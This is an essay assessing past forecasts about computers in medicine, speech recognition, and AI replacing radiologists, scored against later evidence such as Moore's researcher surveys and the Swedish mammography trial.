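### The doctor's day

Some insiders had expected that computers would not change the conversation between doctor and patient. *Medical applications of computers* (1984) predicted that computers would make medicine's orderly information work more efficient. It said the computer was "not likely to introduce change" in the parts of medicine that nobody can describe precisely, which it presented as central to the physician's human qualities.

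For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Christine Sinsky and colleagues had observers follow 57 doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and desk work. Even in the examination room, the EHR and desk work took up 37% of their time. Twenty-one of the doctors who also kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work at night, mostly on the EHR. The researchers had no comparison from the years of paper charts, when doctors also wrote notes and filled in forms, so they couldn't tell how much of this work the computer had added.

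Burnout is harder to trace to the software. Tait Shanafelt and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 6,400 practising American physicians about exhaustion and the systems they used. After allowing for age, sex, specialty, hours and type of practice, they found that doctors who entered orders by computer had 29% higher odds of burnout. Using an EHR was not itself linked to burnout. The survey covered a single point in time, so hospitals that required computerised ordering may already have had unhappier doctors. But HITECH paid hospitals to adopt computerised ordering, which gave doctors a task that clerks or nurses had often done.

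Doctors who did not use electronic records came closest to predicting that the records would give doctors more typing. In 2002 family physicians listed data entry among their main objections, but developers and officials tended to treat such objections as resistance that education could overcome. Schwartz also foresaw organisational and psychological problems, though he expected them to come from computers that did the doctor's thinking.

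Ambient AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note for the doctor to correct, have begun to reduce the time doctors spend on notes. Kristine Olson and colleagues (2025) followed 263 clinicians in six health systems who started using one, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group, and people who volunteer to try a new tool often like it at first. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or none for two months. Doctors given one product spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while the difference for the other product was not statistically significant. The doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, which may partly explain the modest result.

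Ford's second team had assumed that no leap in AI would occur before 2035, and warned that one would change its forecast curves. Adler-Milstein's forecast can be checked sooner, in 2027. In the 2017 announcement of her HITECH results, she said that the money might not feel well spent yet, but that "it will a decade from now", as people kept improving the systems (Medical Xpress, 2017).

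## How well did speech researchers predict speech recognition?

According to Communications of the ACM, the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, an early champion of interactive computing, estimated in 1960 that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965. His estimate was too optimistic. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, published a sceptical letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He wrote in the abstract, reproduced by IEEE (2021), that "general-purpose speech recognition seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited".

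Pierce argued that listeners hear only a small part of what a speaker says and supply the rest from memory. In *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), the speech researcher Sadaoki Furui retells Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need about as much intelligence and knowledge of English as a native speaker has. He also called the research deceptive and a waste of money. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years.

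Pierce said only "far away" and gave no year, so the error in his forecast can't be measured in years. The forecast was right in direction, because the first commercial program for dictating in continuous speech went on sale in 1997, 28 years later. But Pierce also helped to make it right, because his letter led to the closing of one of the leading laboratories in the field. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy had the opposite effect, since it provoked Szilard into looking for a chain reaction.

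### The same statements, five times

Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, avoided the problem of remembering only the famous forecasts by surveying people at a workshop on speech recognition. In December 1997, in Santa Barbara, he gave them twelve statements about the future and asked them to write the year each would become true, or an X for "never". He put the same twelve to the workshop every six years until 2021, adding others until there were thirty in total. Moore and Marxer (2023) published the combined results for the original twelve in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*.

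| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | Answered "never" | Gave their names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | 22% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 4% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 21% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | 11% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 62% |

The median suits these answers because it can include "never" as later than any date, and because a few people gave years such as 5001. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reported that those distant years pulled the mean for the 1997 survey out to 2056.

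The surveys meet several of the conditions for a fair test. Moore fixed the wording in advance, and the respondents were practitioners at one workshop rather than people remembered for being wrong. But they gave a single year and no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Each survey also included only attendees who chose to answer, so a change in the median may partly reflect a change in who responded. A little under half of attendees replied in 1997 and 2003.

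Moore did not publish the 1997 results for eight years. They were surprisingly negative, and after discussing how funding agencies might react, the workshop participants agreed to keep them out of the open literature. Anyone who relied on the field's public statements in 1997 would therefore have thought its researchers were more optimistic than they were.

In 2009, Moore found no correlation between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

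### Six statements against events

Enough has happened to score several of the original statements, at least roughly. The last column gives the date error of the 1997 median.

| Statement | Median in 1997, 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021 | What happened | Date error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation on them | 2000, 2010, 2015, 2016, 2020 | Part of Windows from 2007 | +7 |
| Most automated phone menus accept speech | 2002, 2008, 2015, 2018, 2021 | 18% of contact centres with such menus in 2012 | More than +10 |
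| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | 2007, 2011, 2020, 2022, 2022 | Smart speakers on general sale in 2015 | About +8 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone | 2007, 2010, 2022, 2032, 2030 | They book on websites | At least +19 |
| Machines transcribe as accurately as the average person | 2020, 2030, 2035, 2030, 2030 | 2016 or 2017 on one kind of phone call, not yet on all speech | −4 to at least +6 |
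| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050, 2050, 2050, 2035, 2030 | Unsettled | −24 or lower if it is already possible |

Most of the dates for outcomes come from Moore's online timeline, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. IBM announced in 1998 that it would put its dictation program on new home computers, and in January 2007 Microsoft launched Windows Vista with speech recognition built in. Nearly all new PCs ran Windows, so the statement about dictation came true in 2007. Yet in 2009 the researchers' median prediction was that it would come true in 2015.

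They were probably thinking of dictation that people would want to use. Six months before the launch, a Microsoft manager had tried to dictate "Dear Mom" in front of financial analysts, and the software had typed "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all". In the discussion at the 1997 workshop, many people firmly believed that dictation would reach most PCs but wondered how many owners would choose to use it. They were right to wonder, as most people still preferred typing to talking when Moore, Li and Liao surveyed the general public for *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016).

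Attendees at the 1997 workshop expected the pace of adoption in phone menus to depend on businesses, which would install the systems to cut the cost of answering calls, whether or not callers liked them. That was sensible, but it overlooked the callers' other options. In a worldwide study in 2009, 40% of respondents avoided speech systems whenever possible and 42% used the internet instead of the phone.

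Websites also undercut the expectation that people would routinely book flights by voice. The share of researchers who thought this would never become normal rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015, and respondents said that websites did the job better. In their 2016 paper on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer describe a common theme in the comments, that speech technology might work well enough for a task and still go unused because something else was faster or more private. In 1997 the researchers had judged how soon machines could handle the booking conversation, but customers no longer needed that conversation once they could book online.

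### Matching a human transcriber

Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of words that a machine gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A machine that turns "I was at home" into "I was not at home" has made one error in four words, a rate of 25%. It would have the same error rate if it wrote "I was home", which changes the meaning far less.

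In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched people at transcribing phone calls. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports results on two standard sets of recorded calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives chat. To measure human accuracy, the team added the recordings, without comment, to the weekly batch of work it sent to a commercial transcription company, where one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the system's was 5.8% and 11.0%.

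IBM's researchers thought the human error rates looked high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers do the whole task and a senior colleague check each one's work. After checking, the best transcriber's error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so the team concluded that nobody had reached parity yet and that it was "a distant dream" for CallHome. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. In August 2017 Microsoft announced that it had reached 5.1% on Switchboard.

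Moore's statement, however, compared the machine to the average individual transcriber, while IBM had used its best transcriber with a second person's help. Before their transcripts were checked, IBM's three transcribers had average error rates of 5.7% on Switchboard (calls between strangers) and 7.9% on CallHome (calls between friends). IBM's machine had already beaten the first average, but both companies' machines were well behind the second. Parity therefore came in 2016 or 2017 for the easier kind of call. The 1997 survey's median of 2020 was closer to that than any later survey's. The 2015 respondents said 2030, which was at least thirteen years too late, as Microsoft reached parity on these calls within two years of the survey.

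Someone with a stricter definition of parity could still argue in late 2026 that speech recognition has not reached it. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) report in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that the best systems now have an error rate of about 4.4% across a mixed set of tests, with about 2% on speech read aloud and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. They ran a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open model, on clear recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. The transcripts had an error rate of about 10%, and most of the wrong words changed the meaning. Stronger systems exist, so this result is a better guide to what ordinary users get than to the limit of the technology.

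*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares machines with people more directly. It checked machine transcripts of 600 American radio clips against human transcripts and found an error rate of 5.14%. When a second person transcribed 100 of the clips, the two people differed on 2.57% of the words. By that measure the machine makes twice as many errors as a person, so the 2021 median forecast of 2030 may yet prove about right.

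These machines got this far without what Pierce had thought essential. He was right that a listener has to guess, and modern recognisers do so by choosing the most probable sequence of words for the sounds they receive. They learned to do this from enormous collections of recordings and transcripts. When Microsoft announced parity in 2016, its research chief, Harry Shum, said in *Historic achievement* that it would be "much longer" before computers understood the meaning of what people said.

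### The ten-minute phone call

In three consecutive surveys, the researchers estimated that a machine would be able to talk on the phone without the caller noticing in 2050, though about a third of them answered "never". Nobody has settled whether this has happened yet, partly because the survey statement is loosely worded. "Possible" might mean that one inattentive caller is fooled once, or that most callers are.

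In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on systems that both listen and speak. They recorded 28 people in conversation with nine systems from 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was a person. Listeners judged the machines to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The machines' answers now made sense, but listeners reacted to their regular rhythm, flat emotion and lack of "um" and audible breath.

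Other evidence suggests that people are worse at telling machines from humans when they have less information. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports an experiment on 4,100 American adults, in which those who heard an AI-generated caller correctly identified it as a machine 70% of the time. But listeners recognised real human callers as human only 24 to 46% of the time. They suspected most callers of being machines, so the AI passed as human about 30% of the time, almost as often as a real person did. In written chat, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

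None of these experiments matches the statement. Li's conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds, and ten minutes gives a machine more chances to make a mistake. But Li's listeners knew they were trying to identify machines, while the caller Moore imagined would suspect nothing. Newer voice systems have come out since. The forecast of 2050 now looks about two decades too late, and 2030, the answer in the last survey, looks conservative.

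### Why the dates receded and then came closer

Between 1997 and 2009, the median predicted year moved 18 years later, though only 12 years had passed. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future was "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". In 1997, one respondent answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid for 25 years and would remain so for another 25. The most common answers in the first two surveys did fall about ten years ahead. People also favoured round numbers, especially 2050. Moore took these answers as a sign that the researchers placed most hard problems a fixed number of years ahead. That fits Yudkowsky's point that near and distant breakthroughs can feel alike to an expert.

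Moving the dates back was reasonable at first. In 2005 the best systems still got 20 to 30% of words wrong, and by 2009 several events that the 1997 respondents had expected were overdue. But the researchers were most pessimistic just before rapid progress began. In August 2011, less than two years after the third survey, Microsoft's researchers reported an error rate of 18.5% on Switchboard, a third lower than with older methods. They used deep neural networks, programs that learn their own features from data through many layers of simple units. Two months later, Apple put the Siri voice assistant on its phones. By early 2017 the Switchboard error rate had fallen below 6%.

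Moore and Marxer suggest that Siri and deep learning caused the new confidence of 2015. *Twenty-Five Years of Evolution*, an engineering society's 2023 review, also credits deep learning, along with more data, faster computers and demand for applications. The surveys cannot prove this explanation because the respondents also changed, but the responses to two other statements support it. From 2003, Moore asked when most recognisers would abandon hidden Markov models, then the standard method, which represent speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce a short slice of sound. The median answer moved from 2040 in the 2003 survey to 2025 in the 2015 survey, and the share answering "never" fell from 41% to 9%. He also asked when most recognisers would abandon n-grams, the standard way of predicting each word from the few words before it. Between the same two surveys, the median answer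 moved from 2100 to 2030, and the share answering "never" fell from 47% to 9%. Leading systems now commonly use a single neural network that converts sound directly to words.

The people who built speech recognisers underestimated neural networks, which later replaced their own tools. Fred Jelinek of IBM, who had done as much as anyone to establish the statistical approach, thought hidden Markov models were quite probably a perfect machine for their task, like the wheel. In 1987 Dennis Klatt, a leading speech scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Moore privately that he did not expect neural networks to lead to anything. The researchers' 2009 forecasts were reasonable estimates of how the existing method would progress, but they did not allow for a different method succeeding.

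The 2021 survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 21 people answered, during an online workshop. Thirteen of them gave their names. Moore and Marxer interpret the high share of named answers and the near-disappearance of "never" as signs of diligence, but it could also be that only keen people replied, or that people who sign an answer avoid sounding dismissive. But the main finding doesn't depend on this sample, because the median had already come nine years closer by 2015, when 61 people answered.

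### Kurzweil and the company leaders

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold dictation software until a competitor bought it in 1997, had published forecasts about speech, with dates, in two books. Moore included several of them in the 2003 survey without the dates. Kurzweil expected most text to come from speech recognition by 2009. Researchers surveyed in 2003 gave 2100 as the date, with 47% answering "never", and in 2009 a majority answered "never". Most people still preferred typing in 2016, so Kurzweil's forecast was at least seven years too early.

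Kurzweil did better on translating telephones, which would let two people talk without a common language. He expected them in the 2000s. In 2003 the researchers predicted 2030, and in 2009 they predicted 2040. Microsoft began offering Skype Translator, which did this for a few languages, in December 2014. If Kurzweil's deadline was 2009, he was five years too early, and the researchers were 16 and then 26 years too late. But he had also expected people to use such telephones commonly and for many pairs of languages, and by that test his error is larger. Like the 1997 researchers, but to a greater degree, he predicted well what machines would be able to do and poorly whether people would want it.

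Company leaders made the boldest forecasts about use. In February 2008 Bill Gates said at Carnegie Mellon University that within five years people would do more internet searches by speech than by typing. In 2015, two years after his deadline, the researchers' estimate for when speech would replace typed web search was 2061, and 44% of them thought it never would. The *Communications of the ACM* columnist recalls an industry "guru" who demonstrated dictation and predicted that keyboards would hardly matter in a couple of years. When the columnist tried the machine, it produced letters that did not resemble English.

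Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, did better with a short-term prediction. In January 2016 he said that machines would match people at recognising speech within three years, and that October his own team announced that its system had done so. He could see his laboratory's error rates falling each month, and his company chose how to measure success. A month before his January prediction, he had said that computers would understand people perfectly in under five years, which was much too early.

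Moore's respondents had less reason than these men to sound hopeful, since most answered anonymously and had nothing to sell to the others present. Moore, Li and Liao found that the public was also more hopeful than the researchers.

### Dictation in radiology

Radiologists began using speech recognition long before it matched a typist. According to Applied Radiology, an early automated reporting system at Johns Hopkins Hospital drew little enthusiasm in 1976. Speech recognition followed in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s most radiologists had moved to automated reporting, some reluctantly. The general market was disappointing in the same years. In 2007 a computer magazine listed speech recognition among the twenty worst technologies of all time, though it acknowledged that the technology had found a niche in medicine.

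Radiology reading rooms suited speech recognition software. Price (1998) wrote in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* that machines were still significantly worse than people but did reasonably well for careful speakers in fairly quiet places, when conditions stayed close to those of the training recordings. A radiologist dictates alone, in a familiar vocabulary, to a program that can adapt to one voice. Even an imperfect machine could help the hospital, because a person typically needs four to ten minutes to transcribe one minute of speech, and reports used to wait for a typist.

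Applied Radiology describes the removal of the transcriptionist as a major advance in reducing the time doctors waited for reports. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, but it is plausible because a radiologist who corrects and signs a report on the spot removes a step from the process.

A 2011 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* found that breast-imaging reports made with speech recognition were eight times as likely to contain major errors as reports transcribed by a person. The study's software came before deep learning, which has since made speech recognition much more accurate and more acceptable to radiologists.

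Correcting the software's errors takes up radiologists' time. Suppose a radiologist dictates 50 reports a day of 120 words each and takes five seconds to correct each mistake. If the software gets 5% of the words wrong, it makes 300 mistakes a day, which take 25 minutes to correct. At 2%, the corrections take ten minutes. Reading through the reports to find the mistakes takes even longer, and a typist would have done much of this work at lower pay. Radiologists also miss some mistakes, perhaps because they know what they meant to say.

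Promoters foresaw that typists would lose work, since they sold speech recognition as a way to need fewer of them. In February 2011, hospitals in Leeds planned to cut about 90 of their 370 medical secretary jobs over two years as they introduced a £1.9 million speech recognition system. By March 2013 the project was in serious trouble after patients complained about the system. There is little sign that promoters expected doctors to take over the rest of the typists' work. Applied Radiology's history describes the loss of transcriptionists as a gain and does not mention the radiologists' new task.

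The speech researchers had little occasion to forecast who would correct the machine's mistakes either. None of Moore's thirty statements concerned this, though two described unexpected consequences, with people losing working days to hoarseness and a court rejecting a recording because a computer might have made it. The closest anyone came was a remark at the 1997 workshop that people might get no choice about using automated phone systems. Radiologists had similarly little choice about using speech recognition once their department had bought the software and let the typists go.

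Other employers buying similar systems are now learning about the correction work. Harrington and colleagues cite a 2026 report that AI speech tools do not always save time and can add to workloads, because someone has to check and correct their output.

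## Who was right about AI and radiologists?

In the autumn of 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to the transcript in *Is the singularity near*. "It's just completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do ..." He reasoned that software would get far more experience than any person. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

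The ten years had passed by November 2026. Within about a year of Hinton's talk, a well-known physician from another specialty and several leading radiologists publicly answered the same question, so their forecasts can be compared directly.

### A prediction and a piece of advice

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling. He recalls that nobody objected, including Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers who were on stage with Hinton. Almost ten years later, Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that software would take over the diagnostic reading of images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what other work radiologists do and who is allowed to sign a report, and Hinton had no special knowledge of these.

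The advice also made sense only if the prediction came true quickly. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so someone who started in 2017 would have qualified in 2022 at the earliest. If programmes had stopped admitting trainees in 2017, five classes would have been missing by 2026. At around 1,100 trainees a year, that would be about 5,500 people, or roughly one radiologist in six.

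Andrew Ng of Stanford University, another technology insider, told *The Economist* that a radiologist might be in greater danger from machines than "his own executive assistant" (quoted in Siegel and Schilling, 2017, *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*). Ng gave no date, so his remark can't be scored as right or wrong.

### The oncologist's forecasts

Ezekiel Emanuel is an oncologist who helped design the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform of 2010. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016, he and Ziad Obermeyer predicted that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists". According to AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?*, they reasoned that hospitals would feed digital images straight to algorithms, and that patient safety advocates would eventually recommend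 the algorithms over people.

Emanuel gave timeframes elsewhere. The radiologist Eliot Siegel recalled in an article for the scanner maker Canon Medical that Emanuel's 2016 keynote to the American College of Radiology had suggested radiologists would be replaced within four to five years. Siegel was an opponent of Emanuel and was describing the speech from memory five years later. *Evolution, Not Extinction*, published by Chief Healthcare Executive in late 2017, quotes Emanuel directly as saying that radiologists were "definitely out of a job in the next decade".

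Emanuel argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Driverless cars had gone from scepticism to reality in ten years, he wrote, and reading a CT scan was much easier than driving because no deer runs across the image. The forecasters who expected radiology to move to India had reasoned similarly from call centres. Although Emanuel was a doctor, he was no closer than Hinton to the daily work of a radiology department, and he made much the same error.

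### The radiologists' answers

Radiologists had not anticipated the question. In July 2011 Alexander Margulis, who had proposed the name "interventional radiology" and helped choose the name MRI, published a forecast for the specialty, *The Future of Radiology* (Margulis, 2011). He expected further sub-specialisation, scanners that combine two techniques, and tracers that show how cells use energy, and he mentioned robots as an aid to procedures. He did not mention software that reads images, though by then radiologists were using CAD on most American screening mammograms. The omission is understandable, since that software had helped so little.

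In May 2017 two leading radiologists, Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic and Siegel of the University of Maryland, debated whether computers would replace radiologists within twenty years. Erickson gave the most precise forecast of anyone in the dispute, according to Ridley in *How will AI affect radiology over the next 20 years?* He said software would be able to write reports for mammograms and chest X-rays within three years, for common CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations within ten, and for most diagnostic scans within fifteen to twenty. He still expected radiologists to keep their jobs, as accountants had after the VisiCalc spreadsheet appeared in 1979.

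Siegel's answer on replacement within twenty years was "Absolutely not". He had once offered to wash the car of the first developer whose program could find the adrenal glands more consistently than a briefly trained eight-year-old. A team at the National Institutes of Health had come close enough for Erickson to raise it. Its results used the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two outlines match:

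Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area of the first + area of the second)

If the software and an expert each mark 100 dots and share 70 of them, the score is 0.7. Siegel put the team's result at about 0.65 to 0.68 and thought a fifth-grader would do better. He asked how a program that couldn't find the gland could find a tumour in one.

He argued more broadly that each program handled one narrow task, while radiologists deal with more than 20,000 diseases. Replacing them would take thousands of programs, each with its own collection of labelled images. He doubted that the FDA had the resources to approve even a few dozen. Erickson thought money and political pressure would overcome the regulatory problem, and pointed out that the FDA had already cleared a deep-learning product by comparing its performance with people's.

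That September Siegel told a first-year resident in Portugal, who had asked whether radiology was still a sensible career, that the replacement forecasts were "absolute nonsense". He wrote that even if a perfect image-reading robot already existed, the FDA might need up to twenty years to clear it, and that radiology would be among the last specialties computers replaced. Chan and Siegel (2019), in *Will machine learning end the viability of radiology*, went further, arguing that technical, regulatory and legal obstacles would "definitely preclude" replacement for at least two decades.

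Others gave no dates. RSNA's *The Reality of Deep Learning/Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2017) reports that in November 2017 Paul Chang of the University of Chicago, who had helped develop PACS, told colleagues that deep learning "is not going to replace us" but would redefine them. Having lived through the arrival of PACS and speech recognition, he concluded in Applied Radiology's *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that "we sorely underestimate how long it takes to appropriately consume technology". Radiology's slow move away from film supports his conclusion.

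At the same meeting, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford quoted Hinton's coyote comparison and replied that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't (Stanford AIMI, *RSNA 2017*, 2017). His reply became the profession's slogan. Langlotz explained his reasoning in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019). A catalogue of radiological diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms, most of them rare. He argued that software could learn the common ones, but patients also need someone who recognises the rest.

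Langlotz also discussed the cash machine, which Frank Levy had used as a warning to radiologists. American banks had 60,000 machines and 485,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. The number of tellers has fallen a good deal since then, so the comparison is less reassuring now. The slogan is hard to test because it doesn't specify a date or a share of radiologists. With so many jobs unfilled, a radiologist who ignores AI can still find work.

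These forecasters had a stake in the outcome. Radiologists were defending their profession, though Langlotz also disclosed stock options in companies developing AI for it. A few radiologists disagreed with their colleagues. The neuroradiologist Robert Schier expected machines alone to read most scans within 10 to 20 years, according to *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*.

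### The position when the ten years ran out

The United States has more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, but it still has a shortage. Their number has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans cites another estimate that puts it at $520,000, 48% above 2015. Consumer prices rose by a little over a third in the same decade, so the real gain was modest. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025.

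Hinton's advice was therefore wrong. Cutting off the supply of trainees in 2017 would have roughly doubled the shortage, if job advertisements are a fair measure of it. The forecasts may have made the shortage slightly worse. A second-year radiology resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of the forecasts.

The prediction about images is harder to score, because "do better than radiologists" does not specify a task. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing software that "matches or exceeds" human performance, and reports that the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI devices by early 2026, three-quarters of them for radiology. Gans, drawing on the writer Deena Mousa, describes much narrower tools. Most detect a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest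 part of a day's work.

However, hospitals don't necessarily use the devices the FDA clears. In 2024, when the FDA had cleared nearly 1,000 AI devices, the resident's workstation had one rudimentary AI package, though this is evidence from only one hospital.

The tools have become broader. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program that detects several kinds of abnormality (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). It uses a foundation model, which is trained on a very large general collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. In June the agency gave "breakthrough" status to software from Aidoc that drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own software in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives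 FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The status speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow the company to sell the software. Erickson expected software to be able to write such reports by 2020. If he meant products ready for American hospitals, he was about six years too early.

In September 2026 the company Vara won European certification for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist looking at them, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). The certification covers 32 countries. Most screening mammograms are normal, so the software could remove much of the reading in breast clinics. It is too recent for anyone to know how many clinics will use it.

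### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on what such software does for patients comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual two readers or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

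| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate of false alarms was no higher with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which most resemble missed diagnoses, were 12% less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. In the interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

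This is a much better result than the older software achieved in American clinics, and the random assignment avoids the disputes over before-and-after comparisons in studies of that software. But at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test Hinton's prediction that software alone would do better than a radiologist.

A central dispute now is whether a radiologist working with AI software reads scans better than the software alone. Langlotz gives the example of a program that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Radiologists will still catch some that the program missed, and if the two sets of misses were unrelated, the pair would overlook only one nodule in 200 (5% of 10%). But in practice the program influences radiologists' judgment. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately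 after seeing wrong AI predictions. Radiology Business' *Hello AI, Goodbye Radiology as We Know It* argues that if a radiologist's input makes the software's reading worse, hospitals will have to let the software read alone.

### Hinton's reply

Hinton has revised his forecast twice. In 2023, according to *The New Republic*, he expected deep learning to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. In May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, which would make radiologists far more efficient and accurate.

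The reply is a fair defence of the prediction. Software has moved steadily towards his claim, and if it reaches parity between 2033 and 2038, his outer limit of ten years will have been 7 to 12 years too early. That is an ordinary error for this field, since the Arizona group was about ten years out on when hospitals would start to abandon film. The reply doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because they will still be needed if they and AI read most scans together.

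### Why hospitals wanted more radiologists

Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An aging American population and wider insurance coverage contributed to the increase, as did AI tools that made scans quicker and cheaper to produce.

Reading images also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, by the estimate Gans cites. The rest goes to supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching, and checking whether a requested scan is the right one. If the number of scans and the other work both grow by a quarter, and AI halves the time spent reading each scan, then each scan takes a sixth less of a radiologist's time, and the country needs 1.25 × 5/6, or about 1.04 times as many radiologists as before. If software did all the reading, the country would need 1.25 × 2/3, or about 0.83 times as many. Hinton's advice would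 have removed about one radiologist in six, so it would have been roughly right only if software had taken over all the reading within the decade.

American rules also keep physicians involved, since Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is still unsettled who is liable when software misses a diagnosis, and Gans reports that insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once. Siegel foresaw this question in 2017, when he asked whether an injured patient would sue the programmers, the hospital or the FDA.

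Siegel's forecast has held so far, but two of the obstacles he relied on, FDA approval and the need to build a separate program for every disease, have weakened much faster than he expected. He thought the FDA would be unable to approve dozens of programs. By early 2026 it had cleared about 1,000 for radiology, although some of them do much less than diagnose.

### Is radiology a guide to other jobs?

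Gans calls radiology "a very informative case" for predicting what AI will do to employment. He compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, whose survival means that the air is safe, though its death could have another cause. Radiologists did the kind of predictive task that AI is best at, and they are thriving, so he thinks other workers should be more confident.

*Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on an effective altruism forum, disputes this. It examines ten randomly chosen AI radiology products and finds that patients could not legally use any of them on their own. Hospitals could bill extra for only one, and only alongside a doctor's work. The post concludes that radiologists have good job security because customers can't legally go elsewhere, and because anyone who replaced a radiologist would still have to pay one and might be sued.

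The sample of products is weaker evidence than it seems, because patients don't own CT scanners. The realistic buyer is a hospital that takes the scan and sends it to an AI company instead of a radiologist. Payment rules and the threat of lawsuits are real concerns for that hospital.

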